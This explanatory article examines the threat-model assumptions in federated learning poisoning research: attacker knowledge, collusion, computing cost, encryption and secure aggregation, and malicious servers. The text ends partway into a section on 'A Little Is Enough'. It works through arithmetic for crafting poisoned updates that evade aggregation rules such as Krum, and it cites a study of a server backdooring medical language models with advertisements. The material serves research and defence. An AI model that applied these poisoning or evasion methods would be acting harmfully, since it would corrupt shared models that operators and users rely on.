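# Attacker knowledge and computing cost in studies of federated learning poisoning

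## What does a poisoning study have to assume about its attacker?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not share. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. The server merges the updates into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but often too private to upload. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

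Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check whether a client computed its update honestly. A malicious client can poison the model by sending an update that damages it. Researchers who study poisoning have to decide what the attacker knows and can do, and the damage they measure applies only to that attacker.

Much of what a study has to assume about its attacker depends on who the clients are. In cross-device federated learning, they are phones and other small devices. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical population at a million to ten billion devices, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 in each round of training. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. There are typically 2 to 100 of them, and usually all of them take part in every round.

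### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure is the federated averaging algorithm of McMahan and colleagues. At the start of round t the server holds the global model wₜ, a long list of numbers (the parameters), and sends it to the selected clients. Client k, which holds nₖ training examples, runs stochastic gradient descent: it takes many small steps, each of which changes the parameters so as to lower the model's error on a small batch of examples. The update Δₖ is the difference between the parameters it ends with and wₜ. The server then computes

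wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where n is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. A client with twice the data has twice the weight. In a simpler variant each client computes a single gradient and sends that.

Suppose three clients are training a model with two parameters, currently (1.0, 2.0). In the last column of the table, client B is malicious and wants to move the model exactly as far as honest training would have, but in the opposite direction.

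| | Examples | Weight | Honest round | Round with B malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 100 | 0.25 | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Client B | 100 | 0.25 | (0.2, −0.2) | (−2.2, 1.0) |
| Client C | 200 | 0.50 | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) |
| Weighted average | | | (0.30, −0.15) | (−0.30, 0.15) |
| New global model | | | (1.30, 1.85) | (0.70, 2.15) |

B finds its update by subtraction. A and C together contribute (0.25, −0.10) to the average; B takes this away from the result it wants and divides what is left by its own weight. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case with the same arithmetic: if the server combines updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single malicious client can force any outcome it likes. ("Byzantine" is the older term, from distributed computing, for a participant that may send anything at all.)

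The subtraction works only if B knows what A and C are about to send. If B instead assumes that their updates look like its own honest update, (0.2, −0.2), it sends (−1.8, 1.2). The average is then (−0.20, 0.20) rather than the intended (−0.30, 0.15), but the model still moves the wrong way.

The accuracy of such a guess depends on how alike the clients' data are. The data are iid (independent and identically distributed) if each client's examples are a random sample of the whole, and non-iid if clients differ systematically. Avent and colleagues write that the iid assumption almost never holds in practice, since people in different regions photograph different things and some emoji are popular with only one age group. They add that most experiments imitate this by splitting an ordinary dataset unevenly by label, which captures only one of the ways real clients differ.

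### Types of poisoning

Attacks differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, and studies usually report its impact as percentage points of accuracy lost. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of its behaviour intact. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of an image classifier that labels certain green cars as birds and a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

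Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or untargeted attacks are harder to notice. Sun and colleagues think backdoors are, because the defender does not know which inputs to test. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, reply in effect that a modest untargeted attack is also hard to spot. A company whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

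The other distinction is where the attacker interferes. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only a client's training data, and the client's genuine software computes the update from that data. The classic example is label flipping, such as labelling every handwritten 0 as 9 and every 1 as 8. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, as client B did above. A model poisoner can send any update that a data poisoner could produce, as well as some that no training data could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a gradient of −2.2. However, a model poisoner has to break into the device's software, whereas a data poisoner only has to influence what the device records.

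Model poisoning can also insert a backdoor with a single update. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who first trains a backdoored model w* and then sends the difference w* − wₜ multiplied by n / nₖ, which cancels the averaging (for client B the factor would be 4). Late in training, the honest clients' updates are small, so the new global model is close to w*. The attacker needs some confidence that these updates are small but doesn't need to see them.

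### How the server combines the updates

The server combines updates using a method called its aggregation rule. The example uses plain averaging, which lets one client steer the result. A robust rule limits or discards harmful updates, and five such rules recur throughout the literature.

With norm bounding, the server shrinks any update longer than a threshold to that length, keeps its direction, and then averages as before. With a threshold of 0.5 in the example, B's update, which has a length of 2.4, shrinks to (−0.46, 0.21), and the average becomes (0.14, −0.05). The model again moves in the right direction, but at less than half the pace.

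The median and the trimmed mean both handle each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value among the clients, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved formal guarantees for both rules in this setting, for data that are iid across clients. With three clients and one value cut from each end, the two rules give the same result, which in the example is (0.3, −0.1), close to the honest average.

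Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one whole update and discards the others. Given n updates, at most f of them malicious, the server sums the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the smallest sum. The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so withstanding one attacker takes at least five clients, more than the example has.

Multi-Krum repeats the selection, removing the chosen update each time, and averages the chosen updates, so it uses more of what the honest clients have learned than Krum does. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients, non-iid data and no attack. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and plain averaging 86.6%. Blanchard and colleagues only sketched a proof for the repeated version, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in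 *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present theirs as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

All five easily catch Client B's update, since it lies far from the other two. An attacker who expects a robust rule will send an update closer to the others. Avent and colleagues point out that malicious clients who can see the model or the honest updates may become hard to detect by matching those updates in size and spread. Yet many servers would not check for malicious updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms, of which only three offer Krum or its relative Bulyan, and most rely on plain averaging or something similarly simple.

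### The parts of a threat model

Security researchers call the set of assumptions about an attacker a threat model. For poisoning, it covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, resources and control of clients.

A poisoning study has to assume a goal for its attacker, either an untargeted attack or a backdoor. It also has to assume how much the attacker knows about the current global model, the aggregation rule, the clients' data and the other clients' updates. Blanchard and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker that sees every honest update in a round before sending its own. In other studies, the attacker knows less.

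Researchers have to assume what share of clients the attacker controls. Khan and colleagues use 20%, which they describe as a common benchmark. These clients may be genuine participants with real data that the attacker has compromised, or fake clients that the attacker has enrolled. Researchers also have to assume whether the clients collude, meaning that they share information while computing their updates, and how often the server selects them. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks a tenth of the clients at random each round, the chance that it picks a given client five rounds in a row is one in 100,000. Several published attacks nevertheless assume that malicious clients can act in consecutive rounds of their choosing. With ten million phones and 1,000 selected per round, sizes that Sun and colleagues consider realistic, a single compromised phone would take part an average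 of 0.1 times in 1,000 rounds.

Resources are mainly computing power and the time in which to use it. Studies usually state the first three parts but often leave this one out. Khan and colleagues, Shejwalkar and colleagues, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr in *Manipulating the Byzantine* all describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, in slightly different words, and all three use "capabilities" to mean access to clients and their updates. Avent and colleagues list five characteristics of an attacker's capabilities, from collusion to participation rate. They don't include computing power, though they call the list incomplete. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) generally uses the attacker's "capacity" to mean the level of collusion. Shejwalkar and colleagues price the phones an attacker would have to buy at about $25 each, but they don't price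 the computation those phones would have to do.

Even when a study limits the attacker's computation, the limit can be very loose. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), a study of attackers who do not communicate with each other, allows each one "a polynomial time calculation", meaning that the number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This rules out a brute-force search through all possible updates, but it allows an attacker to retrain the whole model a thousand times before submitting an update. The threat model also forbids contact with anything outside the device, so the calculation has to run on the compromised device itself, perhaps a phone, before the round closes.

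For many attacks the omission is harmless. Averaging a few updates and shifting the result slightly takes very little computation compared with ordinary training. The omission matters when an attack simulates future rounds of training or uses second derivatives of the model's error. Chen and colleagues, unusually, count "extra computation" as a separate assumption, because each round lasts a fixed time and the server leaves out clients that take too long, so a malicious client that is still calculating at the deadline has no effect.

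### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Many papers call their attacks adaptive, a word with two easily confused meanings. In one, the attacker fits the attack to a particular defence, which requires the extra assumption that it knows the server's rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the word this way when they design an "adaptive attack" against DnC, their own aggregation rule, to test it against an attacker who knows how it works. Sun and colleagues don't use the word, but they make the same assumption when they let the attacker know the norm-bounding threshold and stay just under it.

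In the other sense of "adaptive", the attacker recomputes the attack as training proceeds. Avent and colleagues contrast a static attacker, who must fix everything at the start, with a dynamic one, who can adjust during training. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that "online" attackers poison "repeatedly and adaptively". This requires repeated participation and a fresh copy of the global model, and Avent and colleagues note that it is generally of interest only if a client takes part more than once. An attack can be adaptive in one sense and not in the other. For example, an attacker who flips just enough labels to evade a known rule, and does so once before training begins, has adapted to the defence but does not adjust the attack during training.

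An attacker that recomputes its attack in every round has to gather its information and finish its calculation before the server stops waiting. Its strength therefore depends on what it can see of the other clients' updates and what it can compute from them in time. Stating the attacker's goals and the percentage of clients it controls doesn't specify either.

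## What can a client actually see of other clients' updates?

In the standard protocol, clients exchange messages only with the server. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that phones could hardly set up a private channel to one another without trusting the server to help. A client receives only the global model, and only in the rounds it joins. An attacker who takes over a phone can read everything the server sends to it and alter everything it sends back, but still can't see other clients' updates. The server sees every update in every round unless something hides them from it.

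An omniscient attacker therefore has roughly the server's view of training. A malicious client can try to get close to that view by inferring the other clients' updates from the global models it receives, or by reading those updates on their way to the server.

### Working backwards from the global model

Under plain averaging with equal weights, the change in the global model over one round is the mean of the clients' updates. Let n be the number of clients in the round. A client that knows n can multiply the change by n to get the sum of all the updates, subtract its own, and divide by the number of other clients:

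mean of the others' updates = (n(wₜ₊₁ − wₜ) − own update) / (n − 1)

Suppose three clients train a model with a single parameter, and the server averages their updates. The parameter moves from 2 to 2.4, and one client sent an update of 0.3. The three updates add up to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the client can work out that the other two add up to 0.9 and have a mean of 0.45. It cannot tell whether the other clients sent 0.45 each, 0.2 and 0.7, or −1 and 1.9.

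With only two clients, the "mean of the others" is the other client's exact update. If the same model moves from 2 to 2.4 and one client sent 0.3, the other must have sent 0.5. Two hospitals that train a model together under plain averaging can therefore work out each other's updates after every round. In larger groups, malicious clients can pool what they know and subtract all their own updates to get the mean of the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Model Aggregation for Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which only one client is honest and the others learn exactly what it sent.

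If the server weights clients by how much data they hold, a client needs to know its own weight instead of n. Client B in the earlier three-client example has a weight of 0.25, and its update was (0.2, −0.2). The honest round moved the model by (0.30, −0.15). B subtracts a quarter of its update, (0.05, −0.05), and finds that A and C together contributed (0.25, −0.10). B needed this figure for its attack but can calculate it only after the round is over.

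The delay is built into the protocol, because the server can publish an average only after it has collected the updates. B can still use the old figure in the next round, but its attack will be off by as much as A and C's contribution has changed. If they contribute (0.20, −0.10) this time, the first parameter ends up 0.05 lower than B intended. The survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes a more cautious use of the recovered mean, in which the malicious client penalises candidate updates for differing from it, so that the update it sends resembles the honest updates of the previous round.

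### What spoils the calculation

The client needs two successive global models. In cross-silo training it usually has them, since every organisation joins every round. Phones join far less often. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google long used to train models for its Gboard keyboard, and its replacement. In the older system, a phone could contribute at most once in 144 hours. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English-language model, this limited each phone to eight contributions, at least 561 rounds apart. The difference between one model a phone received and the next one it received was therefore the sum of hundreds of averaged updates, each taken over 6,500 phones.

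An attacker who controls many phones can see the models from more rounds by pooling what those phones receive. When Google trained a Japanese-language model on the older system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and each round used 6,500. If the server had chosen uniformly at random from all of them, an attacker would have needed about 5,500 phones to average one per round, and would still have had none in more than a third of the rounds.

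A client can roughly estimate the mean of the others' updates without knowing n. By rearranging the formula, we can write this mean as the change in the model plus a correction, which is the change minus the client's own update, all divided by n − 1. In the example with one parameter, the correct answer is 0.45, and a client that wrongly believes there are ten participants gets 0.41. With thousands of participants, the correction is close to zero, and the client can use the change in the model as its estimate. The client does need to know how the server applies the average. In the version of the protocol in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024), the server multiplies the combined update by its own learning rate, and a client that doesn't know this rate will get the scale wrong.

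Many servers add random noise to the average to protect privacy. If noise of 0.1 pushes the parameter in the example to 2.5, the client calculates 0.6 instead of 0.45. For the English-language model, Google's older system used a noise multiplier of 7.38, which is roughly the ratio of the noise's spread to the largest contribution the server accepts from one phone. Noise on this scale hides what any single phone sent. But training would fail if the noise also hid the average of thousands of phones, so a client can still see an approximate version of that average.

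The formula fails in different ways under different robust aggregation rules. Suppose the three updates in the example are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, and the server takes their median. The model moves by 0.3, and the client that sent 0.3 wrongly concludes that the others' mean is also 0.3. But Krum can reveal more than averaging does, because it changes the global model by one client's whole update. If a client sees the model change by something other than its own update, it has obtained another client's complete update, a round late and without the sender's name.

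Asynchronous systems have no clear rounds. Daly and colleagues cite Meta's Papaya system, in which phones upload their results independently and the server adds them to the model with varying weights. A client that has two versions of such a model does not know how many updates separate them or how each was weighted.

### Reading updates on the way to the server

None of this gives the attacker the individual updates of the current round, which many published attacks require. Some studies explain how the attacker might get them. In proposing the defence *FedReview*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that clients either send their updates over unencrypted channels or all encrypt them with the same secret key. They concede that separate keys might stop the attacker, but argue that managing keys for many users would be difficult and expensive.

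This argument is weak for encryption in transit. Websites routinely use transport layer security (TLS), in which the two ends of each connection agree on fresh keys, so one visitor has no key to another's traffic. Federated learning software does the same. According to NVIDIA's documentation, FLARE, its open-source platform for federated learning between organisations, uses mutual TLS by default. The client and the server each prove their identity with a certificate, and a provisioning tool creates the certificates and private keys for every participant. FLARE also has an unencrypted "clear mode", but NVIDIA says it is typically used behind a proxy that has already received the traffic over TLS. An attacker would have to be inside the operator's own network to read updates there.

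*FedReview* itself gives attackers another way to see other clients' updates. In each round, its server sends all the updates to a random group of other clients, who test them on their own data and rank them, so a compromised reviewer receives every individual update in readable form. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and the server picks ten reviewers, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 89%. The reviewers see the updates only after everyone has submitted, so the attacker cannot use them in the same round, but it learns far more about that round than it would from an average.

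In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) study systems in which each client adds noise to its update before sending it, so that not even the server sees the original. They distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A "global" attacker has the noisy updates of all benign clients, a "partial" attacker knows only how many benign clients there are, and a "local" attacker does not know even that. They assume that the global attacker intercepts the updates between the clients and the server, and justify this by citing earlier papers that assume the same. They do not explain how the attacker gets past encryption, although their main attacks need little or none of the information a global attacker has.

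Bi and colleagues, who train detectors for spam messages and Android malware, disagree. They argue that an attacker could read benign clients' updates only by compromising the server or by a successful man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker sits between client and server and poses as each to the other. They consider both impractical and exclude them from their threat model. This fits how FLARE works, since an impostor would need credentials that the client accepts as the server's. NVIDIA warns, however, that the system's security depends on participants keeping their credentials safe.

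A third group of researchers has the attacker eavesdrop on radio signals. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, places a malicious device near the benign ones, where it picks up the models that some or all of them transmit. The device represents the similarities between these models as a graph, alters the graph with a neural network, and generates a malicious model that resembles the others, all within the same round. *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of eavesdropping.

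Radio signals are easy to pick up, but the data they carry is normally encrypted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the clients might use TLS, but argue that cryptography prevents eavesdropping only "to some extent", citing work on deciphering encrypted information from limited initial data. But the attack needs the numerical parameters of each model, so the attacker would have to break the encryption of many devices before the round closes. The attacker also couldn't be within radio range of 6,500 phones chosen from millions. Eavesdropping is more plausible when a few sensors in one building send their updates unencrypted.

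Even an attacker who intercepts every update has to wait for the slowest benign client to send its update before computing a malicious one, and may then miss the round's deadline.

### One key for all clients

The shared key in *FedReview* is more plausible than the unencrypted channel, because some systems do give all clients the same key. They use it for homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* explains that TLS protects updates on the way to the server, but the server can still read them once they arrive. With homomorphic encryption, only the clients hold the key, so the server combines updates it can't read and returns an encrypted result for the clients to decrypt. In NVIDIA's test on a medical imaging model, homomorphic encryption raised training time by about 20% and the size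 of each message from 19 to 283 megabytes.

NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.he* (2021) shows that FLARE generates a single set of keys and writes the secret key into every client's start-up files, but not into the server's. Any client could therefore decrypt any other client's update if it obtained the encrypted version.

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026) describe such an attack step by step for a faster variant of the method. Alice encrypts her update with her own key, encrypts that key under the homomorphic key that all clients share, and sends both to the server. Eve, another client, intercepts both messages, uses the shared key to recover Alice's key, and then uses Alice's key to recover the update. To prevent this, Costa and colleagues propose protecting each client's key with either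 a random mask or a second layer of encryption that only the server can remove. In their test with 12 clients, neither remedy reduced accuracy, and the masks added almost no overhead.

In a system like NVIDIA's, the encrypted updates also travel inside a TLS connection, so Eve would have to break that first. It would be easier for her to work with an accomplice at the server, which has all the encrypted updates and lacks only the key. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says that using a shared key requires a strong assumption that the server colludes with nobody who holds it. It describes an alternative that splits the key so that all participating clients must cooperate to decrypt anything. *SenseCrypt* (2025) instead gives the key to a separate trusted party, which decrypts only the combined model.

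### Hidden from the server or hidden from the clients

Most of these protections are designed to limit what the server can infer, and they do much less to limit what a client can infer about other clients' updates. The last column of the table assumes plain averaging and a client that joins consecutive rounds.

| Protection | What the server's operator sees | What another client can learn |
|---|---|---|
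| TLS only | Every update | The others' previous average |
| Secure aggregation | The sum of the updates | The others' previous average |
| Homomorphic encryption with one shared key | Encrypted updates | The others' previous average, and any encrypted update it obtains |
| Aggregation in trusted hardware | The new global model | The others' previous average |
| All training in trusted hardware | The models that the approved program releases | Only models that the operator passes on |

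Secure aggregation protocols let the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If A's update is 0.4, C's is 0.3 and they agree on 5.0, A sends 5.4 and C sends −4.7. The messages still add up to 0.7, but neither reveals its sender's update on its own. An eavesdropper who broke the TLS encryption would see only these masked values.

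However, the server still sends clients a global model that contains the sum, so a malicious client can subtract its own update as before. Secure aggregation even helps keep that calculation exact, because the server tends to stay with averaging. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all compare individual updates, which a server that receives only the sum cannot do in the usual way.

A trusted execution environment can hide more. It is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read, and it can prove to outsiders what program it is running. If only the aggregation runs inside one, the clients still receive every new model. To hide the model from them too, each client would also have to train inside one. Kairouz and colleagues doubted in 2019 that phones could do this, because many lacked the hardware and the rest might be too weak. Organisations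 have better machines, and NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a version in which the model stays sealed even on the participants' own computers, mainly so that they can't steal it. This also prevents them from subtracting anything from the model. NVIDIA still labels the feature a technical preview and lists remaining risks, including code that an attacker inserts before the protection starts and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

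Google's new system for Gboard has no client updates. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and all training then takes place in trusted hardware on Google's servers. A key service releases the decryption keys only to programs that the phone approved when it uploaded the data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes this service as part of an earlier system for collecting statistics. Daly and colleagues report that Google already uses the new system in production, for models of up to 10 million parameters.

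Under this design, a malicious phone receives no global model and sends no update, so it cannot subtract successive models to estimate other clients' updates or submit a hand-written update of its own. It can still upload false training data, which makes it a data poisoner with almost no view of training. The design also relies more heavily on the hardware. Kairouz and colleagues had advised strongly against sending raw data instead of updates to trusted execution environments, since a breach would expose much more, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation has known security limitations.

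### When the server is the attacker

A malicious server has what the omniscient attacker needs, unless something hides the individual updates from it. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies such a server in the training of language models that answer medical, legal and mental health questions. The server stores the clients' updates, reconstructs some of the training text from them, inserts advertisements into that text and trains the finished model on it just before release. The backdoor worked nearly every time, and the server had to reconstruct text from only 5 to 20% of the updates.

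An attacker who controls the server doesn't need malicious clients. It can change the global model directly, without disguising an update or outweighing the honest ones, so its success is weak evidence of what a client could do with the same information. A study that gives malicious clients every current update has to assume someone with partial access to the server, such as an employee who can read its memory but not alter the model, and who passes the updates to those clients while the round is still open.

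In some systems a participant acts as the server. FLARE offers swarm learning, in which the software randomly picks one of the participating organisations each round to combine the updates. With ten organisations, a malicious one would be picked in about one round in ten. Unless trusted hardware protected the aggregation, it could then read every update and decide the outcome.

Secure aggregation protects individual updates from a malicious server only if enough of the clients are real. Kairouz and colleagues point out that the server chooses who takes part, so it can fill a round with fake clients. If it knows every update but one, it can subtract them from the sum to recover the remaining one. Similarly, when only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's.

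## What knowledge do published attacks assume?

A malicious client receives the global model and can often work out an average of the other clients' past updates. Many published attacks use far more information. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses 100 clients by default, 20 of them malicious. In a round of that size, an attacker may use all 100 honestly computed updates, only the 20 that its own clients computed, a single one, or none, depending on the study.

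### From every update to none

The strongest assumption comes from a defence paper by Blanchard and colleagues, in which the malicious clients know the server's rule and every other client's update, and can work together. This suited their aim of proving that Krum is safe, because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against one that knows less. The assumption is less suitable for showing that an attack works, because the attack may fail without that knowledge.

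Several early attacks still assumed an omniscient attacker. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), Xie, Koyejo and Gupta tested aggregation rules against malicious clients that add up all the benign gradients, reverse the sign and multiply the result by 10²⁰. The attacker hardly needs to know the benign gradients, since a client could wreck a plain average just as thoroughly by doing the same to its own gradient. In *Fall of Empires* (2019), the same researchers proposed a subtler attack that also requires omniscience, in which malicious clients send the reversed mean of the benign gradients, shrunk enough for Krum to select it.

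In their full-knowledge case, Fang and colleagues give the attacker every client's training data and model, although the attack uses only the models. They concede that this case has limited applicability in practice and use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat.

Other attacks need just one benign update. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, includes the Mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy one benign client's update and so give that client's data too much weight. The attacker still has to obtain that update before the round closes.

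An attacker with less knowledge sees only what its own clients produce. In Fang and colleagues' partial-knowledge case, each compromised client first trains honestly, and the attacker uses the 20 resulting models to estimate what the other 80 clients will send. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction between full and partial knowledge, and assumes the attacker knows the aggregation rule in both cases. "Partial knowledge" has no standard meaning. Wang and colleagues, for example, use it for an attacker that knows only the number of benign clients.

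An attacker that controls one client, or several that cannot communicate, can use only each client's own data and the global models that client has received. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED for this situation. In their introduction, they describe an attacker without access even to the compromised clients' data, but in their threat model each client has its own data, and the attack begins by training on it. They call theirs the first study of model poisoning without collusion, but Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier backdoor attack, alternating minimisation, from 2019, which typically uses a single malicious client with no access to the others' updates. XFED differs because it is untargeted and uses many clients at once, each working alone.

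Fake clients usually have no genuine data, so an attacker who uses them has only the global models to work from. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) presents such an attack, PoisonedFL, which requires no knowledge about the genuine clients. However, one person controls all the fake clients and can coordinate them, whereas XFED's clients cannot coordinate. PoisonedFL therefore assumes less information than XFED but more coordination.

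Some random noise attacks require the least knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the "Gaussian" attack draws each number from a bell curve centred on zero, which requires no information about anyone. Fang and colleagues test an attack of the same name but fit the bell curve to the honest models of all 100 clients, so an attack's name doesn't reliably indicate what its attacker knows.

### Knowing the aggregation rule

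An attacker may also know the aggregation algorithm, which the server uses to combine the updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr define four types of attacker, based on whether the attacker knows this algorithm ("agr" in their labels) and whether it knows the benign updates.

| | Knows the aggregation rule | Does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees the benign updates** | agr-updates | updates-only |
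| **Does not see them** | agr-only | agnostic |

An agr-updates attacker can test a malicious update before sending it by running the server's rule on the benign clients' actual updates. An agr-only attacker has to run the same test on updates computed from its own clients' data. The other two attackers don't know the server's rule, so they must keep their malicious updates close enough to the benign ones to pass whatever rule the server might use. The agnostic attacker also has to estimate where the benign updates lie.

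Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that the agr-updates attacker has "limited practical significance". They study it anyway because earlier work commonly used it to gauge how severe poisoning can be, and because it lets a service provider test its own aggregation rule. Following earlier work makes results easier to compare but doesn't make the attacker more realistic. The second reason is better, because a provider usually holds all the updates and can easily simulate this attacker, and a rule that survives the test should also survive an attacker that knows less. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr include the updates-only attacker for a similar purpose, to find the most damage that their rule-independent attacks can do.

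Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also say that no leading untargeted attack had thoroughly considered both kinds of knowledge. This understates the work of Fang and colleagues, who had already considered separately whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule and whether it knows the benign clients' models. When their attacker doesn't know the rule, it assumes one and hopes that the attack also works against the real one. Fang and colleagues report that this works to varying degrees, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that the attack then has no noticeable impact.

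In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 experiments, 10 of the 50 clients (20%) are malicious, and all 10 hold genuine data. The agnostic attacker, which they call the weakest possible in federated learning, can therefore combine ten honest gradients. An XFED client has one, and a fake client without data has none.

An attacker can also know a rule without knowing its settings, such as how many values the trimmed mean discards, or any information it keeps from earlier rounds. Adaptive federated averaging, one of the rules that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attack, gives each client a weight that falls when the server rejects the client's update. Their attacker knows the formula but not the current weights, so it assumes that all clients have equal weights. The researchers expect that the attack would be stronger if the attacker knew the exact weights.

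Whether an attacker could learn the aggregation rule depends on the operator. Fang and colleagues point out that an operator may publish its rule to win trust, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr note that an operator can keep the rule or its settings secret.

When they test the trimmed mean, both studies also assume that the server knows how many clients are malicious and sets the rule accordingly. Fang and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, to get a lower bound on the threat. A real operator would have to guess the number, and guessing too low would make the system easier to attack.

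### Pooling and collusion

Suppose an attacker controls three clients that train honestly and get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for one parameter of their updates. The attacker can pool these values, which have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, to estimate the mean and spread of the benign updates. An attacker who saw only the 0.2 could not tell how typical it was. The partial-knowledge attackers of Fang and colleagues and the agr-only and agnostic attackers of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr can all pool their updates this way.

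Mouri and colleagues rule this out. By their definition, a non-collusive attacker exchanges nothing, openly or indirectly, with the other malicious clients or with an outside command server while it prepares its harmful update. They also state the condition formally. Let Kᵢ be everything that client i knows when it writes its update, and Pᵢ what it knew before the round, such as its software, its data and earlier global models. The client is non-collusive if, for every other client j,

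(Kᵢ − Pᵢ) ∩ (Kⱼ − Pⱼ) = ∅

Clients i and j may not have learned any of the same things during the round. If j sent i its honest update, both would have that update, and the intersection of what they had learned would no longer be empty.

The formula works only if Pᵢ includes the current global model, which all selected clients receive at the start of the round. If the model counted as new knowledge, any two clients would have knowledge in common and no attack could be non-collusive. Read literally, the formula also subtracts whatever the clients told one another in earlier rounds, which would allow them to pool last round's updates. Mouri and colleagues cannot intend this, since their threat model forbids all communication with the outside.

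The definition does allow a plan the attacker fixes in advance. In the scenario that Mouri and colleagues describe, copies of the same malware work toward the same goal on many phones without contacting one another. Even an attack that divides up the work could qualify. In the distributed backdoor attack, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, the attacker splits a trigger pattern into pieces, and each malicious client trains on data containing a different piece. If each copy of the malware arrived with its piece, the clients would not need to communicate with one another during training.

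Collusion also lets clients coordinate what they send, which can help them even if they have learned nothing about the benign updates. Blanchard and colleagues show this for a simpler rule than Krum, which adopts the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. That update is the one nearest the mean of all the updates. The rule is safe against one malicious client but not against two. Suppose three benign clients send 0, 0.1 and 0.2. One malicious client sends 99.7, which pulls the mean far from the benign updates, and its accomplice sends 25, which is the mean of all five. The server adopts 25. If the pair knew nothing about the benign updates and guessed 0 for all three, the accomplice would send 24.925, and the server would still adopt it.

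Attacks on Krum itself use the same kind of support. Fang and colleagues have one malicious client send the harmful model and the other 19 send near-copies, so that the harmful model gets a good score for having close neighbours. Clients that cannot communicate could do this only if the attacker chose the harmful model in advance or each client could calculate it from information they all have.

Mouri and colleagues consider collusion impractical on a large scale. To control 20% of a million phones, an attacker would have to keep 200,000 of them in contact through a botnet. This difficulty applies to compromised phones, but an attacker could run many fake clients on a single computer.

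### The dispute over *A Little Is Enough*

Researchers disagree about what one of the best-known attacks requires. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), malicious clients shift every parameter by an amount that is small compared with the ordinary differences between clients. For each parameter, they calculate a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and all send μ + zσ, where z is a small number such as 1.5. With the three values above and z = 1, each would send about 0.62.

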